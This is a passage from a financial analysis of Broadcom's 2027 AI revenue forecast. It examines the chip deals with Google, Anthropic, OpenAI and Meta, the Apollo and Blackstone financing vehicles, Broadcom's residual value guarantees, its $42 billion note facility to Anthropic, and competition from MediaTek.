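| Meta | 3 gigawatts through 2028 | April 2026 | Order received for the first gigawatt |
| Two unnamed customers | $6 billion of chips | By June 2026 | Purchase orders |

Broadcom disclosed the Google and Anthropic agreements in April. It agreed to develop future TPUs for Google and to supply networking and other components for Google's AI racks through 2031, according to Digital Look. The 2031 date clearly applies to the components, but Google may not have to keep buying TPUs from Broadcom until then. When Blayne Curtis of Jefferies asked in June whether Google had promised a fixed amount or a share of its orders, Tan said only that the commitment was very substantial in dollars.

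Anthropic's agreement is larger and more conditional. Broadcom described the 3.5 gigawatts as part of "multiple gigawatts" that Anthropic had committed to, according to the filing quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. But Verdict reported that Anthropic's use of the capacity depends on its continued commercial performance. That condition could release Anthropic from its commitment in a downturn, when Broadcom would most need a firm contract.

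The April announcements may also explain why Tan later spoke of 5 gigawatts. Anthropic expected to get the new TPUs partly through Google's cloud service and partly through Broadcom, and the Financial Times put the total at close to 5 gigawatts, according to Digital Look. If Tan meant that total, Google would be the buyer for about 1.5 gigawatts of Anthropic's capacity, which would make the forecast safer because Google can easily pay.

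OpenAI and Broadcom announced their plan for 10 gigawatts in October 2025 based on a term sheet, which is normally an outline of a deal. In June, Tan spoke of "a contractual commitment to deploy 1.3 GW in 2027," which sounds much firmer. But his wording doesn't make clear whether OpenAI has to buy the chips or Broadcom has to deliver them, and in September he called the same 1.3 gigawatts a "planned deployment."

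Meta has placed an actual order, but at most the first four months of deliveries fall in fiscal 2027. The $6 billion from the unnamed customers would be about 5% of the $115 billion forecast even if all of it arrived that year.

Broadcom's accounts give some idea of how much of this is binding. Of the $164.6 billion of firmly committed revenue at 3 May, Broadcom expected to record about 30%, or $49 billion including software, within 12 months. Yet AI chips alone should bring in more than $38 billion in the first six of those months, so customers must be buying many of them on short or cancelable orders. Broadcom also warned that its main chip customers sometimes delay orders.

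### Who buys the chips and who pays rent

Tan said in September that four of the six customers were financially secure enough to pay for their own chips. For Anthropic and OpenAI, Broadcom has helped create the AI XPV Platform, which it announced with the investment firm Apollo on 9 June (Apollo, 2026). The platform is meant to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028, and its first investors were Apollo and Blackstone, another investment firm.

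The first deal raised $35 billion to provide Anthropic with a little over 1 gigawatt of computing capacity at sites that Fluidstack operates, with deployment starting in mid-2026 (Converge Digest, *Broadcom, Apollo, and Blackstone Launch AI XPV Platform*). The money therefore pays mainly for 2026 Ironwood TPUs, not for the chips in the fiscal 2027 forecast.

The investor that took over Broadcom's rack and lease agreements in June used a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to own a particular set of assets. The vehicle raised its money in four layers. The table's debt amounts come from Forkast. Its interest rates and equity come from 李's *博通联手阿波罗、黑石打造350亿美元AI融资平台，Anthropic成首个大客户*, which drew on a Financial Times report.

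| Layer | Amount | Return to the investor | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior A1 notes, sold to banks | About $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
| Senior A2 notes, sold to insurers and other institutions | About $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| Class B notes | $4.5 billion | About 8.5% | No |
| Equity from Atlas SP Partners, an Apollo company | $0.8 billion | Whatever is left | No |

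The vehicle buys the racks with this money and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the rent to repay its lenders. Broadcom gets cash for its chips at the start, and Anthropic gets a gigawatt of computing capacity without having to raise $35 billion itself. *Anthropic, the financing before the filing*, by Cape Fear Advisors, points out that the borrowing appears on the vehicle's books rather than Anthropic's because the vehicle owns the hardware.

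If the rent has to repay the full $35 billion over five years at an average interest rate of 6%, Anthropic will owe about $8.3 billion a year. Anthropic can afford that, even after paying for electricity and buildings, if each gigawatt brings in the $30 billion of annual revenue that Tan suggested.

### What Broadcom guarantees

If Anthropic stops paying, the vehicle can sell the chips. If the sale doesn't raise enough to repay the senior notes, Broadcom makes up the difference under a residual value guarantee. The guarantee doesn't cover the Class B notes.

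Jack Adair, an analyst at Melius, cited the $29 billion maximum exposure in Broadcom's 10-Q for May on the September call. The exposure rises as more racks go into service and falls as Anthropic pays its rent. The maximum is slightly below the $30 billion of senior notes, probably because Anthropic will have started paying before the last racks arrive. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks to reduce its loss.

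If Anthropic stopped paying after two years, the vehicle would still owe $18 billion on the senior notes. Broadcom would then have to pay $0.5 billion if the racks sold for half of their original $35 billion price, or $11 billion if they sold for a fifth.

The second case may be more realistic. Anthropic would be most likely to default if demand for AI had collapsed or newer chips had made its computing uncompetitive, and either would also lower the price of used TPUs. Google might well want them at a low price, but it would know that the vehicle had few other buyers, because few other companies have experience running large numbers of TPUs.

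Adair asked whether each future gigawatt would bring a similar exposure. Thuener declined to give a general figure because terms would vary by deal. Earlier on the call, Thuener had called the guarantees "modest" and low risk. S&P Global Ratings, however, classified the first deal as negative for Broadcom's credit, although Broadcom kept its A- rating, according to Miller (2026), in *Understanding Broadcom's $35 Billion AI Financing and Its Implications for Investors*.

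### A $63 billion deal for 2027

The second deal matters more for Tan's forecast. In August, Broadcom was in talks with Apollo and Blackstone to raise more than $60 billion for chips for Anthropic and others, according to *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026). On 26 October, the partners announced a $63 billion transaction for Anthropic alone, with deliveries starting in calendar 2027. The release, *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (Broadcom, 2026), doesn't mention Apollo.

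The structure is similar. A new vehicle will buy XPUs and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the first-lien debt, which is repaid first if the vehicle has to sell the chips. Blackstone alone is providing the committed part of the second-lien debt, which is repaid next. Broadcom is guaranteeing residual value up to the full amount of the first-lien debt.

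The release doesn't give that amount. If it is the same share of the total as in June, about 85%, Broadcom's new guarantee is worth up to $54 billion. With the earlier $29 billion, that would be $83 billion, about three and a half times the cash Broadcom held in August. Broadcom would lose that much only if Anthropic defaulted when both guarantees were near their peak and the chips were worthless, which is very unlikely. But "modest" is hard to defend. The day after the announcement, Broadcom filed a notice under the heading US regulators use for new debts and off-balance-sheet obligations, according to AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026).

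The release also gives no capacity in gigawatts, so the $63 billion could plausibly cover either the 3.5 gigawatts in the April filing or all 5 gigawatts. For 3.5 gigawatts, it comes to $18 billion per gigawatt, within the $15 billion to $20 billion range that analysts had long used. For 5 gigawatts, it comes to $12.6 billion per gigawatt, close to what Stacy Rasgon calculated in September.

The deal would account for 55% of the forecast $115 billion if all the money went to Broadcom and every chip arrived by October 2027. Some chips will probably arrive later, and some of the money may pay for interest and fees. Even so, the new vehicle could pay for considerably more than analysts at the bank Mizuho expected in March. According to Tom's Hardware, they forecast that Broadcom would earn $42 billion from Anthropic in 2027.

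Both deals are for Anthropic. Broadcom and its partners don't appear to have announced one for OpenAI. At $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts would cost roughly $20 billion to $26 billion. Jalapeño production has already started, so OpenAI will need that money soon.

### Broadcom's own loan to Anthropic

Broadcom had also agreed to lend to Anthropic directly. Reuters reported on 1 October that the loan was in the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock-market listing (published by KSL as *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*). The full contract became public on 26 October.

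Under this contract, Broadcom accepts notes (promises to pay later) in place of the quarterly rent that an Anthropic subsidiary owes it for equipment. The limit is $42 billion, and Anthropic can't draw any of it in cash. Interest is 9% a year, or 13% on notes issued during a "Breach Period," and is added to the debt each quarter, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). At 9%, $1 billion of rent left unpaid for five years would grow to $1.56 billion.

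The contract took effect on 31 March, the week before Broadcom announced the Anthropic capacity. On 2 September Thuener told investors that the platform relied on outside partners "rather than providing the direct financing ourselves." That was true of the platform, but Broadcom had committed to direct financing five months earlier. An investor on the call could easily have concluded that no such loan existed.

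It is unclear how much of the loan Anthropic will use. In both announced deals, Anthropic pays rent to a vehicle, whereas the notes cover only rent owed to Broadcom. The loan may therefore be mainly a fallback for equipment that outside investors don't finance. If Anthropic does use it, Broadcom will have delivered hardware for only a promise of payment and will still have to pay its own suppliers in cash.

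### Is Broadcom funding its own sales?

Ehsan (2026), in *Broadcom Is Lending One of Its Biggest Customers $42 Billion*, objected that the loan makes Broadcom both seller and lender in the same deal. Such a seller can report strong sales while its shareholders take on the risk that the buyer won't pay. The guarantees raise a milder version of the same problem. Campbell and Pau, in *Inside Broadcom’s Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*, presented the June venture as a way to increase demand. Anthropic itself warned in its prospectus that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest, according to Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*.

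A well-known precedent is Lucent, an equipment maker that lent heavily to young telecom companies in the late 1990s so they could buy its products. Many of those companies failed after 2000, and Lucent lost both the loans and the customers.

Tan responds that the demand already exists and customers lack only the cash. In September he compared Anthropic and OpenAI to two geniuses in a remote place who need help getting to college. Thuener said the platform made it easier to deliver chips "where demand is already locked in." Tan later said the October deal "validates that there is capital available to finance such growth."

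Tan is probably right that the labs want the computing. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $30 billion in April, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Verdict. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Rijo, and spent $8.9 billion on computing. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reported that less than a third of that spending went to serving customers. So Anthropic earns far more from its customers than it spends on computing to serve them, and it chooses to spend most of its computing budget on research.

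The interest rates also suggest that Broadcom isn't creating the demand. Lenders accepted about 8.5% on the Class B notes without Broadcom's guarantee. If the whole $35 billion had carried that rate, Anthropic's rent would have been about $8.9 billion a year instead of $8.3 billion, which would hardly have changed its plans. But probably no one would have lent $35 billion on those terms. Tan said in June that these customers "otherwise might have difficulty getting access to our technology."

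His claim that the deals prove outside capital is available is weaker. About 85% of the money in the June deal came from lenders whom Broadcom protects, so they were mostly judging Broadcom's ability to pay. Only the remaining $5.3 billion depended entirely on Anthropic and the value of the chips. Thuener's statement that the partners "independently underwrite" the assets is true of that part, but much less true of the rest.

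Anthropic's commitments also last much longer than its customers' commitments to it. By 30 June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*), while its own customers can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). With five-year leases and a 6% interest rate, the two vehicles alone would require about $23 billion of rent a year, roughly 70% of Anthropic's annualized first-half revenue. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, so Anthropic could lose sales and funding at the same time in a slowdown.

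For Broadcom's 2027 forecast, though, the financing mostly reduces the risk. Anthropic and OpenAI account for about 6 of the 10 gigawatts planned for that year, and without outside money a large part of the forecast would be in doubt. Once a financing vehicle has committed funds, it can pay for chips in 2027 even if investors lose confidence in AI companies that year. Any losses from a default would come after Broadcom had reported the revenue. The guarantees therefore make it more likely that Broadcom will pass $100 billion in fiscal 2027, but they could cost it some of the profit on those sales in 2028 or later.

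### Google's other suppliers

Google can pay for its chips without Broadcom's help, but it can also buy them elsewhere. In June, Tan said that Broadcom would like to win every TPU design but that, as Google's needs grew, "we fully expect that there'll be some diversity of sources for them." MediaTek was already working on the TPU 8t.

Google avoids Broadcom's markup by working with MediaTek, and it could also do more of the work itself. It already owns the TPU's architecture and software. Broadcom turns the architecture into a layout that TSMC can manufacture, and supplies the high-speed connections and packaging. These jobs are difficult, but Google can afford to hire people who know how to do them.

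Tan argued on a September call that Broadcom was still faster than MediaTek, because it had begun shipping the TPU 8i ahead of MediaTek's 8t even though work on the 8t had started earlier. Early shipment is valuable when a customer is short of computing, but if Ming-Chi Kuo's survey is right, Google is still considering a larger share for the 8t in 2027. When Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked on the same call why Google wasn't taking more chips from Broadcom even though it kept saying it was short of supply, Tan replied at length about Anthropic and OpenAI.

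The cut that Kuo reported in November, about 1 million TPU 8i chips, would be worth $15.2 billion at the third-quarter price. If Broadcom had included all of those chips in its forecast and found no other buyer, its fiscal 2027 AI revenue would fall to just under $100 billion. That is unlikely, because Anthropic wants the same chip and already has financing for at least part of its order. But selling the chips to Anthropic would make Broadcom's forecast depend even more on a customer whose debts it guarantees.

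After 2027, Google's choice of designer could affect Anthropic's orders too. Anthropic plans to deploy the Broadcom-designed 8i in 2027, but Tan has not said which TPU will fill the 10 gigawatts he expects Anthropic to add in 2028. If Google gave MediaTek the main design for that generation, Broadcom could lose some business from its two largest TPU customers at once. Anthropic may also want its own chip. The Information has reported that Anthropic was in talks to have Samsung manufacture one. Such a chip would come too late for fiscal 2027, but Anthropic could be using it before its five-year leases on Broadcom's hardware end.
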